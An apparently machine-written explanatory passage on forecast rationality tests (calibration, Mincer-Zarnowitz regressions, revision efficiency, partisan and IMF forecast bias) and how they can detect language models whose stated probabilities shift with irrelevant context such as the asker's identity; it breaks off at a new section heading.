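# Using forecast rationality tests to find irrelevant context in AI judgments

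## Forecasts, errors and irrelevant context

Forecast rationality tests are statistical checks on how well a forecaster uses information. Economists developed them for predictions of prices, sales and growth. They are based on the idea that if forecasters make full use of what they know, nothing they know should predict their mistakes. The same check works on the probabilities that a language model states. Suppose Anna and Ben each ask a model, in the same words, how likely a claim is to be true. Only the name on the account differs, yet the model gives 70% to Anna and 60% to Ben. If the name has no bearing on the claim, at most one of those probabilities can be right.

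Anna and Ben are made up, but similar shifts do occur, and most are smaller. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 reports lower confidence to some well-known AI researchers than to ordinary users. "Hidden conditioning" is a descriptive label for this pattern, not an established technical term. It means that a model offers a judgment as if it were about the question alone, when the judgment depends on some unstated feature of the context.

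### Answers as forecasts

A forecast here is any stated probability that a claim is true, provided someone can check the claim against a source other than the model. The claim can be about a past event, such as a medieval battle. Let $Y = 1$ if the claim is true and $Y = 0$ if it is false, and let $p$ be the model's probability that it is true.

A yes or no answer can be treated as $p = 1$ or $p = 0$, but this is crude, because a model that can only answer yes or no will look overconfident unless it is always right. So researchers often ask for a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses one prompt that has the model rate its confidence in an answer from 0% to 100%. Sometimes the model gave the answer itself and sometimes the user supplied it, so the answer's source is also part of the context. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence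 to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses a prompt with ten verbal classes, where "Likely" means 60–70% and "Almost certain" means 90–100%. Classes this wide hide a shift from 61% to 69% but make one from 69% to 71% look like a whole step.

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $Y - p$. For a forecast of 70%, the error is +0.3 if the claim is true and −0.7 if it is false. A single error proves very little, because claims forecast at 70% should turn out false three times in ten. The useful definitions therefore all use averages.

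A forecaster is unbiased if the errors (outcome minus forecast) average zero. If a forecaster gives 70% to ten claims and seven are true, the seven errors of +0.3 and three of −0.7 sum to zero. Calibration is stricter. It requires that, at every level of $p$, the event happens in a share $p$ of the cases given probability $p$. Suppose a model gives 90% to ten claims of which seven are true, and 10% to another ten of which three are true. The average errors are −0.2 and +0.2, so the model is unbiased over the twenty claims, but it is overconfident at both levels and therefore not calibrated. Efficiency is stricter still, and requires that no information the forecaster had can predict the errors.

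Accuracy is a separate matter, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of $(p - Y)^2$, where lower is better. A true claim at 70% costs 0.09 and a false one 0.49, so the ten claims above score 0.21. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squares for both rain and no rain, which makes his version run from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure. Ten rain forecasts in his example score 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who says 30% every day (it rained on three of the ten). Brier wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. It works because, if the true probability is $q$, the expected score in the modern version is

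$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = q$.

The same formula shows why the Brier score is poor at detecting hidden conditioning. If the claim in the opening example has a 65% chance of being true, the answers to Anna and Ben are each off by five points. Each error adds 0.0025 to the expected score, which would be 0.2275 even for the best forecaster with the same information. The ten-point gap between the two answers therefore raises the expected score by only about 1%.

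### Why the errors of a good forecast are unpredictable

Let $I$ be all the information the forecaster has. The best probability is the expected value of the outcome given that information, $p = E[Y \mid I]$. It follows that

$$E[Y - p \mid Z] = 0 \quad \text{for any } Z \text{ contained in } I.$$

This means the errors average zero within every group of cases that the forecaster could have picked out beforehand. In each state of information, the error averages zero by the definition of $p$. Anna's questions are a collection of such states, so their average error is an average of zeros, which is zero. If Anna's claims come out true more often than the model's probabilities imply, someone who knew only the model's answer and Anna's name could improve on that answer, so the model did not use all the information it had.

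*Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) calls this the "key property" of optimal forecast errors and derives the others from it. With no $Z$, it reduces to unbiasedness. With the forecast itself as $Z$, it gives calibration, which the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression of outcomes on forecasts tests. The full property implies both, but the reverse doesn't hold. Someone who forecasts 30% every day is calibrated if the event happens on 30% of days, even if they ignore all information about which days those will be.

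The idea behind the tests owes much to *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961). Muth proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, that the economy generally does not waste information, and that the expected price is an unbiased predictor of the actual price. He meant this as a description of markets, not as advice to firms.

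A forecast is always efficient with respect to some set of information. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a forecast ideal relative to an information set if it matches the true distribution of the outcome given that set. Always forecasting the overall rate, for example, is ideal relative to no information. Diebold and Lopez conclude that full optimality can't be tested, only optimality with respect to the variables included in the test. So a model whose errors are unrelated to the user's gender may still have errors that vary with the user's dialect.

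### When context should change the answer

Call the question $X$ and the context variable $Z$. The context is irrelevant if, once the question is known, it carries no further information about the outcome:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, Z) = P(Y = 1 \mid X).$$

A patient's age helps determine whether chest pain means a heart attack, but the age of the person asking has no bearing on whether the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066.

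An efficient forecast changes with context when the context is relevant. Suppose a disease is present in 70 of 100 older patients with certain symptoms and in 60 of 100 younger patients with the same symptoms. A model that answers 70% for the older patients and 60% for the younger ones has errors that average zero in both groups. If it had to answer 65% for everyone, its errors would average +0.05 for the older patients and −0.05 for the younger ones, so a patient's age would help predict the error.

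$Z$ must be information the forecaster had at the time. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and on two in B. The mayor of A complains that, on the days that turned out dry, the forecast chance of rain was much higher for A than for B, which kept tourists away. The mayor has grouped the days by the weather that followed, which nobody knew in advance. If the days are grouped by city instead, the errors average zero in both places.

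A model has to use a person's group when the group is part of the question. US law drafts men and not women, for instance, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. Such cases make up half of the 16,000 questions that Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote for *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They also reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Hidden conditioning mostly involves the asker's group, which is not part of the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, have a workable criterion for that situation, which is that an identity term is relevant if removing it would change the information needed to answer. They asked Llama 3.3 the same factual questions under 18 stated identities ("I am" followed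 by a religion, an age group, a level of education and so on), and accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities.

The criterion doesn't work for questions whose answer depends on the user. Someone who asks for a film recommendation, for example, presumably wants one that suits them. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found that chatbots give racially stereotypical recommendations whether users state their identity or reveal it indirectly, but they concede that bias and personalization are hard to tell apart in practice.

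Even for a plain fact such as a date, the asker's identity might be evidence if the model can't recall the answer. For example, history teachers may ask trick questions more often than tourists do. A claim from a teacher would then be slightly less likely to be true, and giving it a lower probability would be efficient. In an experiment, the researcher can remove any link between asker and truth by assigning askers to questions at random. A shift in probability between askers then can't be a good use of information within the experiment, but it could still come from a tendency that makes the model more accurate elsewhere, where people choose their own questions.

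### Errors that cancel

An overall calibration check can miss all this. Anna and Ben now stand for two groups of users, and both groups ask about the same 200 claims.

| Claims | Share true | Model's answer to Anna's group | Model's answer to Ben's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harder claims | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 100 easier claims | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The model is perfectly calibrated across the 400 pooled answers. Of the 100 answers at 60%, 60 are about true claims, and of the 100 at 80%, 80 are. The 200 answers at 70% cover Anna's 100 harder claims, 60 of which are true, and Ben's 100 easier claims, 80 of which are true, so 140 of the 200, or 70%, are about true claims. But the model gives Anna's group a probability ten points higher than Ben's on every claim, and its errors average −0.05 for her group and +0.05 for his.

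Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use the term "grouping loss" for the error that arises when cases share a score but have different true probabilities. In their medical example, a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to every patient in a set made up of two subgroups. Everyone in the first subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of the second do.

Errors of this sort are common in language models. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks and often found overconfidence on some kinds of input and underconfidence on others, although some combinations of model and benchmark had little more than a uniform bias. Their method averages $Y - p$ over inputs that a trained network places close together, so researchers don't have to define the groups in advance. On artificial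 data with three hidden clusters, where the overall check found almost no miscalibration, the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. The study is good evidence that overall calibration can hide substantial errors, but it varied only the questions, not who asked them, so it doesn't show whether the asker's name affects a model's judgments.

If the groups are known, the natural remedy is to require calibration within each one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this multicalibration when it holds for every group in a specified collection, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, where the groups could be prompt topics such as medicine. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that coarse groups leave a loophole. A lender can assign every member of a poor community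 the community's average chance of repaying and stay calibrated for that community, while disadvantaging the members who would certainly repay.

### Two ways to test

An outcome test checks whether the errors vary with the context. The simplest version is a regression,

$$Y - p = a + bZ + u,$$

with $Z = 1$ for Anna's group, $Z = 0$ for Ben's, and $u$ for the remaining noise. Efficiency implies that $a$ and $b$ are both zero. In the table, $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is −0.10. The test is valid for relevant context too, since a model that gives age its proper weight in a diagnosis has $b = 0$, and one that ignores age or leans on it too heavily does not. The price is that somebody must know the true answers, and that single errors are noisy. At 70% their standard deviation is about 0.46, so when the two groups ask different questions it takes a great many of them to find a gap of 0.10 (and a researcher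 who tries many context variables will find some gaps by luck).

A paired-prompt test is easier to run because it doesn't require knowing whether the claims are true. The researcher puts the same question to the model under two contexts and averages the difference between the answers, which is +0.10 in the table. Each question's difficulty cancels out because it is the same in both contexts. If both groups get identical questions, the outcomes cancel as well, and $b$ is the paired difference with its sign reversed. The true answers then show only which group's probabilities are further off. A paired test measures the context's influence, which is a mistake only if the context is irrelevant. For the old and young patients above, the test would show a ten-point shift even though the model is making no mistake.

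In this simple form, both tests can also miss a real difference. Suppose half of the claims have a 90% chance of being true and half have a 40% chance. The model gives Ben's group the correct probability for each claim but gives Anna's group 65% every time. The errors average zero for both groups, and so does the paired difference, but Anna's group gets worse forecasts, with an expected Brier score of 0.2275 against 0.165 for Ben's. To catch this, a researcher has to compare the Brier scores or look at the size of the difference on each question, ideally alongside the differences that appear when the model gets the same prompt twice.

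## Business forecasts of 1953–63: the first regression test of unbiasedness and efficiency

The easiest variable to test a forecaster's errors against is the forecast itself, because the forecaster certainly knew it. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) turned this idea into a regression and applied it to American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963. They had eight sets of forecasts, labelled A to H, from groups of business economists, banks, financial magazines and the economics departments of large corporations. Most of their examples use sets E, F and G, which came from a large opinion poll and from small teams of analysts. The forecasters gave no explicit method, but the test needs only a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes, so it also suits a language model that a researcher can only query.

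The main results are for annual levels of gross national product (GNP), personal consumption, business spending on plant and equipment, and industrial production. Mincer and Zarnowitz measured each outcome by the first annual estimate that the responsible agency published.

### The diagram and the regression

The test began with a diagram that the Dutch economist Henri Theil had introduced. Each point represents one year, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Perfect forecasts lie on the 45-degree diagonal, and points above it are years in which the forecast was too low. If the forecasts are unbiased, the point for the average forecast and average outcome lies on the diagonal.

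The other points matter too. Suppose the best-fitting straight line through them is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it in the middle. Then high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low, even though the errors average zero. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore fitted the line

$$A = \alpha + \beta P + v,$$

where $A$ is the outcome, $P$ the forecast and $v$ whatever the line leaves unexplained. The joint hypothesis is $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, which puts the line exactly on the diagonal. If the data reject it, separate tests of the average error and of the slope show where the trouble lies.

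They call a forecast "efficient" when $\beta = 1$. This is much weaker than efficiency in the full sense, because a slope of 1 only rules out a linear relation between the errors and the forecast itself.

The joint hypothesis is also stricter than unbiasedness. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) gives an example. At the bank's longer forecast horizons, the fitted line departs from the diagonal, but at the fourth horizon it crosses the diagonal close to the average forecast of about 2.46%. The forecasts at that horizon therefore show little sign of bias, although the slope differs from one.

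### Splitting the error into three parts

The regression also shows how much of a forecaster's inaccuracy comes from each kind of mistake. Let $u = A - P$ be the forecast error. The mean square error is the squared average error plus the variance of the errors:

$$E(u^2) = [E(u)]^2 + \sigma^2(u).$$

Subtracting $P$ from both sides of the regression gives $u = \alpha + (\beta - 1)P + v$. Least squares makes $v$ uncorrelated with $P$, so the variances of the two terms simply add up, and

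$$E(u^2) = \underbrace{[E(u)]^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2(P)}_{\text{slope}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2(v)}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Adding a constant to every forecast would remove the bias part, and stretching or shrinking the forecasts around their average would remove the slope part. No linear adjustment can remove the residual.

Forecast G of GNP averaged \$459.9 billion over eleven years, against an actual average of \$458.1 billion. The fitted line was $A = 32.5 + 0.925P$, and the mean square error was 62.85 (in squared billions of dollars).

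- The bias part was 2.9, or 4.6% of the total.
- For the slope part, $(1 - 0.925)^2$ is 0.0056. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 82.3, which gives a variance of about 6,160 after multiplying by 10/11, because the published figure divides by ten instead of eleven. The product is about 34.6, and the published share of 54.8% comes to 34.4. The difference is rounding.
- The residual was 25.5, or 40.6%.

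The slope of 0.925 is close to 1, but its departure from 1 accounts for more than half of the error because the forecasts covered a very wide range. On the fitted line, a forecast of \$380 billion goes with an outcome of \$384 billion, and a forecast of \$560 billion with one of about \$550 billion. The linear correction would have cut the typical (root mean square) error from \$7.9 billion to \$5.1 billion. But it uses all eleven outcomes, which no forecaster had at the time, and Mincer and Zarnowitz expect such a correction to help in future only if the economy and the forecasting method stay much the same. GNP rose in most of these years, so the high forecasts are mostly the late ones, and the regression can't distinguish a forecaster who exaggerates from one who grew more optimistic over the decade.

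| Forecast of GNP | Average error (\$bn) | Typical error (\$bn) | Slope | Bias share | Slope share | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +10.8 | 16.7 | 0.950 | 39.4% | 5.4% | 55.2% |
| F | +4.9 | 8.8 | 0.957 | 28.1% | 14.0% | 57.9% |
| G | −1.8 | 7.9 | 0.925 | 4.6% | 54.8% | 40.6% |

Forecast G had the worst slope of the three but was the most accurate. Its mean square error was about a quarter of the 237 that Mincer and Zarnowitz got by extrapolating GNP from its past values. Forecast E, at 279, was less accurate than the extrapolation, though it would have been more accurate if both had been linearly corrected. So a forecast that fails the test may still be useful, and the failure shows how to improve it.

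### Nine slopes from eleven years

All nine sets of annual forecasts, which covered four series, had slopes below 1. The slopes ranged from 0.605 for plant and equipment to 0.968 for one of the industrial production forecasts, and eight were above 0.9. Most sets failed the test of the joint hypothesis at the 10% level. Mincer and Zarnowitz attributed these failures largely to bias, mainly forecasts of GNP and consumption that were too low. Two of the three industrial production forecasts passed easily.

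Comparing variances is a quick way to see the same pattern. When $\beta = 1$, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors. The forecasts should therefore vary less than the outcomes, but they varied more in all nine cases.

The evidence is thin, though, because each regression uses only eleven annual observations, or ten for plant and equipment. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.95 for the plant and equipment slope. Industrial production forecast E passed with a slope of 0.950, but its interval runs from about 0.74 to 1.16, so it could still be quite inefficient. The 10% significance level is also lenient. Because the nine tests cover nearly the same years, partly with the same forecasters, one unusual year can count against several forecasts.

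The upward trends in GNP and consumption also make the forecasts look better than they are, because predicting last year's figure plus a little is enough to get a slope near 1. When Mincer and Zarnowitz restated the forecasts as changes from the previous year, the GNP slopes fell to between 0.68 and 0.77 and the consumption slopes to 0.50 and 0.53. They attribute the drop mainly to a correlation between the errors and the previous year's level, and partly to poor data on that level at the time of the forecast. The forecasters had apparently not made full use of the previous year's level, which the first regression had left out.

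### Revisions that follow earlier revisions

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) bases a test on repeated forecasts of the same event. Suppose a forecaster puts next year's growth at 3.0% in March and cuts that to 2.6% in April. If 2.6% is the best estimate in April, the May forecast may be higher or lower, but it should average 2.6%. If cuts like this are usually followed by another cut of 0.1 points in May, the forecaster should have said 2.5% in April.

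For successive forecasts $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of one event, the condition is

$$E[p_3 - p_2 \mid p_2 - p_1] = 0.$$

It holds because $p_2$ is the expected outcome given what the forecaster knows at the second date, including the first revision. Any later change must come from news, which by definition the forecaster can't foresee. Nordhaus uses the term "weak efficiency" for forecasts whose revisions and errors are both uncorrelated with past revisions.

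Testing the revisions doesn't require knowing the outcome. Nordhaus (1985), in an earlier version of *Forecasting Efficiency*, notes that studying revisions can sometimes also give a more powerful test. This makes sense because events after the last forecast affect the outcome, which adds noise to the errors but not to the revisions.

Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, the correlation between successive revisions was positive. Efficient forecasts would give positive and negative correlations about equally often, so chance is a poor explanation even if many of the tests overlap. The forecasters moved in the right direction but too slowly. Nordhaus and Durlauf had already concluded in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984) that forecasters absorb news slowly, and that this pattern fits a dislike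 of large, rapid changes, which might make them look inconsistent.

The test is easy to get wrong. Franses (2019), in *Professional Forecasters and January*, ran the regression

$$\text{update}_t = \alpha + \beta\,\text{update}_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

on monthly forecasts of next year's growth in 13 countries or regions, mostly from 1995 to 2018. In twelve of them the slope was within 0.05 of zero, which looks like efficiency. But "next year" moves forward every January, so the January update compares forecasts of two different years and isn't a revision at all. Without the January data, all 13 slopes were positive, between 0.08 and 0.21, and only Norway's was not statistically significant. The slope for Germany went from −0.01 to 0.21.

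Franses used the average of many forecasters, which makes the result harder to interpret. If news reaches some forecasters a month before others, the average will drift in one direction for two months, even if every individual makes full use of what they know. A single language model that revises its own probability doesn't have this problem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applies a related slope test to models that receive evidence piece by piece.

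### Yes/no outcomes

The same regression works when the outcome is 1 or 0 and the forecast is a probability. Galbraith and van Norden (2008), in *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts*, fit $Y = a + bp + u$ and test $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Ordinary standard errors are wrong for this regression because they assume the same variance at every forecast. The variance of a yes/no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but less than 0.05 at 95%. Robust standard errors allow the variance to differ from case to case. Galbraith and van Norden use a kind that also allows for errors that are correlated over time, as they tend to be in recession forecasts. In their simulations with 250 forecasts, a test meant to give 5% false alarms gave 7%. They found strong evidence of miscalibration in professional forecasts of US recessions and inflation.

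A straight line has another drawback with probabilities. It treats a step from 98% to 99% like one from 50% to 51%, although the first roughly doubles the odds and the second barely changes them. The logistic version works with the logarithm of the odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p).$$

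*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* credits this approach to the statistician David Cox, who proposed it in 1958. Calibrated forecasts have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. When $a$ is zero, the forecasts are too extreme if $b$ is below 1, which means the forecaster is overconfident, and too close to 50% if $b$ is above 1. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have an infinite logit, so a researcher has to leave them out or move them slightly inward. This choice can affect the result if a model gives many such forecasts.

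Here is a made-up overconfident model that judges 240 claims:

| Model's probability | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 20% | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |

The average probability is 50% and half of the claims are true, so the model is unbiased. The logistic regression nevertheless gives $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. This slope halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and a stated 80% (4 to 1) becomes 67% (2 to 1). The straight-line regression gives a slope of 0.6 on the same data because it uses probabilities instead of log-odds.

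The same error split applies to the Brier score, which is a mean square error. The model's score of 0.225 is the sum of 0 from bias, 0.020 from the slope and 0.205 from the residual. Correcting the overconfidence would therefore improve the score by about 9%.

A likelihood-ratio test of the joint hypothesis compares the probability of the observed outcomes under $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ with their probability under the best-fitting values. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, and it should exceed 5.99 in only about 5% of large samples if the model is calibrated. In the example it is about 34, and the 95% interval for $b$ is roughly 0.35 to 0.65. With only 48 claims in the same proportions, the statistic would be 6.8, and in samples of that size the test would often fail to detect even this much overconfidence.

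Franses had proposed a test of this kind for yes/no outcomes, and *Testing for Bias in Forecasts for Independent Multinomial Outcomes* (Franses and Paap, 2025) extends it to any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, the formula reduces to the logistic regression above. For each setting, Franses and Paap simulated 10,000 data sets with four possible outcomes. Even with 50 forecasts, the rate of false alarms was close to the intended 5%, and the test's power rose quickly at 100 and 250 forecasts. When only the slope was wrong, a test of the slope alone had more power than the joint test. They also predicted the last cracker purchase of each of 136 households and found no sign of bias in the predicted probabilities.

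These results are encouraging, but small samples with rare outcomes remain a problem. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56 for a model tested on 160 pregnancies, only 23 of them with the disease. That is almost as overconfident as the made-up model, but the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 1.09. Because this includes 1, the slope of a calibrated model, the slope alone can't rule out calibration.

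Researchers also can't assume that one correction suits every forecaster. Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, so some researchers multiply the log-odds by a fixed $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 70% into 81%. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied that factor to the average forecasts of an ensemble of language models, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

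### What a pass leaves open

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't even guarantee calibration. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2024) describes a hierarchy that medical statisticians use, in which "weak" calibration means a logistic intercept of 0 and slope of 1, and "moderate" calibration means calibration in the ordinary sense. A model could be too low at 60% and too high at 75% and still have a fitted line on the diagonal. Diebold and Lopez mention one remedy, which is to add powers of the forecast, such as its square, to the regression so that it can detect a curve.

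Groups that differ from one another are harder to notice. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted logistic slopes to the prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. For weather contracts in their last hour the slope was 0.69, so prices were too extreme. For political contracts between two days and a month before the end it was 1.83, so that a price of 70 cents a week ahead corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Pooling such markets can produce a slope near 1 that describes neither of them. (Le estimates that roughly half of the raw variation in slopes is noise, despite the millions of trades, because trades on the same event share an outcome.)

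Anna's and Ben's groups are a worse case because their pooled forecasts are calibrated at every level. A regression on all 400 answers gives an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, and adding powers of the forecast would not improve the fit. Separate straight-line regressions give a slope of 2 for both groups, with an intercept of −0.8 for Anna's and −0.6 for Ben's.

*Testing the efficiency of oil price forecast revisions in times of COVID-19* (2025) reports that oil-price forecasters now mostly revise independently of their own past revisions, unlike the forecasters in Nordhaus's tests. But a broader test of the revisions against 75 public variables and an earlier value of each, 150 in all, gave only limited support for efficiency.

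"Strong" calibration, the top level of the medical hierarchy, requires forecasts to be right within every combination of known characteristics. The statisticians who proposed the hierarchy consider this neither achievable nor strictly desirable for medical risk models. To search for hidden conditioning, a researcher only needs to add the one suspected context variable to the regression beside the forecast, as economists have done with forecasters' politics.

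## Economic forecasters whose errors follow politics

To find out whether a forecaster's errors depend on a context variable, a researcher can add that variable to the regression:

$$e = a + b\,p + c\,Z + u.$$

Here $e$ is the outcome minus the forecast $p$, and $Z$ is something that should not matter, such as politics. An efficient forecaster has $a = b = c = 0$. The conditions on $a$ and $b$ repeat the intercept-and-slope test, while $c$ measures how much outcomes differ between groups that received the same forecast.

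Anna's and Ben's groups, whose pooled answers passed the intercept-and-slope test, show what the extra term adds. With $Z = 1$ for Anna's group, the regression now gives $a = -0.6$, $b = 1$ and $c = -0.2$. Among the claims that the model put at 70%, 60% of Anna's were true and 80% of Ben's, which is the difference of −0.2. (Without $p$ in the regression the coefficient was −0.10, because that version compares the groups' average errors over the same claims.)

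Economists have looked for such a $c$ in forecasts by people and institutions with political ties.

### Party affiliation and growth forecasts

The *Wall Street Journal* surveys 25 to 50 economists at a time and publishes their names with their forecasts. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) used the names to look up political donations, voter registrations and partisan jobs. They assigned a party to 111 of the 233 forecasters (55 Democrats and 56 Republicans) and compared the two groups' forecasts of economic growth two quarters ahead from 1986 to 2023.

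| President | Democrats' average forecast | Republicans' average forecast | Democrats' average miss | Republicans' average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 2.60% | 2.64% | 1.42 points | 1.50 points |
| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% | 2.80 points | 3.16 points |

The two groups forecast nearly the same growth under Democratic presidents. Under Republican presidents, the Republicans forecast 0.44 points more growth, so the gap widens by 0.40 points (standard error 0.11).

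The context variable here is an interaction, the match between the forecaster's party and the president's. This lets the researchers hold a lot fixed. They fitted

$$F_{jt} = \gamma_j + \gamma_t + \beta\,(\text{Dem}_j \times \text{Pres}_t) + \varepsilon_{jt},$$

where $F_{jt}$ is forecaster $j$'s forecast in month $t$, $\text{Dem}_j$ is 1 for a Democratic forecaster and $\text{Pres}_t$ is 1 under a Democratic president. The term $\gamma_j$ is a separate constant for each forecaster, which takes care of people who are always optimistic. The term $\gamma_t$ is a constant for each month, which takes care of any news that moves all forecasts equally. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.45 points.

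The dependent variable in this regression is the forecast, but using the forecast error would give an equivalent result. Everyone who forecasts in a given month is predicting the same growth figure, so the month constant absorbs the outcome, and the coefficient in the regression on errors would be exactly −0.45. The design works like a paired-prompt test, with two kinds of forecaster in place of two kinds of user. If both groups were efficient, each group's forecasts would match actual growth on average under Republican presidents, so the two groups' average forecasts would be the same. A lasting gap means that at least one group is inefficient.

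We need the outcomes to tell which. Republicans' forecasts missed by more under Republican presidents, but in the simple comparison the difference was 0.27 points, well within the noise (standard error 0.39). With the forecaster and month constants, it was 0.165 points (standard error 0.073), or about 5% of the Republicans' typical miss under Republican presidents. The constants make the estimate much more precise because forecasters' errors mostly rise and fall together. The month and the forecaster's identity account for 97% of the variation in the size of the errors.

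The gap in the forecasts is better established than the loss of accuracy. Blinder and Watson (2016), in *Presidents and the US Economy*, found that the economy has grown faster under Democratic presidents, mainly because of milder oil shocks, better productivity and better conditions abroad rather than more expansionary policy. Forecasters who were unusually optimistic under Republican presidents would therefore have tended to make larger errors, whatever the reason for their optimism. If growth had happened to be stronger in a few of those years, the same forecasts could have looked accurate.

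The president's party also changed only five times in the period, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than forecasts (6,375). When Kay and colleagues dropped each president in turn (Reagan and the elder Bush together), the estimate stayed between 0.37 and 0.50. They also looked at about a year around each midterm election, when control of Congress may change but the president doesn't. On an eight-level scale of party control, each step towards the Democrats raised Democrats' forecasts by 0.09 points relative to Republicans'. This is probably their best evidence that the effect follows politics rather than some other difference between presidencies.

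In the later version, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) estimate the gap at 0.3 to 0.4 points, which Lakdawala (2025) equates to 10–15% of average growth. They found no such gap for inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Their explanation is that forecasters combine a prior belief with a noisy signal, and give the prior more weight when the signal is noisier. If the two parties' priors about growth differ by one point and the prior has a weight of 0.4, the forecasts differ by 0.4 points. For a variable that is easy to forecast, the weight might be 0.05 and the gap too small to notice. If language models behave similarly, a user's identity should affect their answers most on questions where they have little information.

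### IMF forecasts and votes at the United Nations

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth and inflation forecasts for most countries, and the United States is its largest shareholder. In *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008) tested whether the errors in these forecasts depend on a country's relations with the United States. They used the autumn forecasts for the following year, for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Their main $Z$ is the share of a country's votes in the UN General Assembly that were in line with the United States. The regression also includes the forecast, a constant for each country and other variables such as debts to the IMF and approaching elections.

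The result for growth depends heavily on the method. In an ordinary regression, a rise of ten percentage points in voting agreement is associated with 2.1 points more overprediction, which is hard to believe. A method designed for short panels gives 0.22 points, significant only at the 10% level. Leaving out countries with high credit risk changed the sign of the ordinary regression's estimate.

The country constants are one likely reason for the instability. Including a constant for each country in effect subtracts the country's average over all seven years, including years after the forecast. Suppose growth in 2001 is unexpectedly poor and the IMF sensibly lowers its forecast for 2002. The lower forecast reduces the country's average, so the 2001 forecast looks high relative to that average in the same year that it was too high relative to actual growth. Even an efficient forecaster's errors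 would seem to depend on the forecast. The coefficient on the growth forecast was indeed 0.76 in the ordinary regression and 0.01 with the other method.

The inflation results are firmer. With $V$ for the share of votes in line with the United States and $E$ for the share of the year that falls within twelve months before an election, the short-panel method attributes this much overprediction to politics:

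$$-3.2V + 5.8E - 11.1VE.$$

Kenya voted with the United States 21% of the time and had an election coming, so the formula gives an overprediction of about 2.7 points. The IMF overpredicted Kenyan inflation in 2002 by 3 points, when actual inflation was 2%. For France in 2001, with 54% agreement, the formula gives an underprediction of 1.8 points. An approaching election lowers the inflation forecast only above 52% agreement, so nearly all of the French figure comes from the formula's first term, which is not statistically significant by itself. The evidence is therefore stronger that countries at odds with the United States got overly pessimistic forecasts before elections. The interaction between votes and elections was significant, with the same sign, in five of six further checks on subsets of countries.

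These effects are on the forecast errors, so a forecaster who knew the voting record could in principle have corrected for them. But the correction would rely on estimates from seven years of data, and Dreher and colleagues did not test it on later forecasts.

### Observed and assigned context

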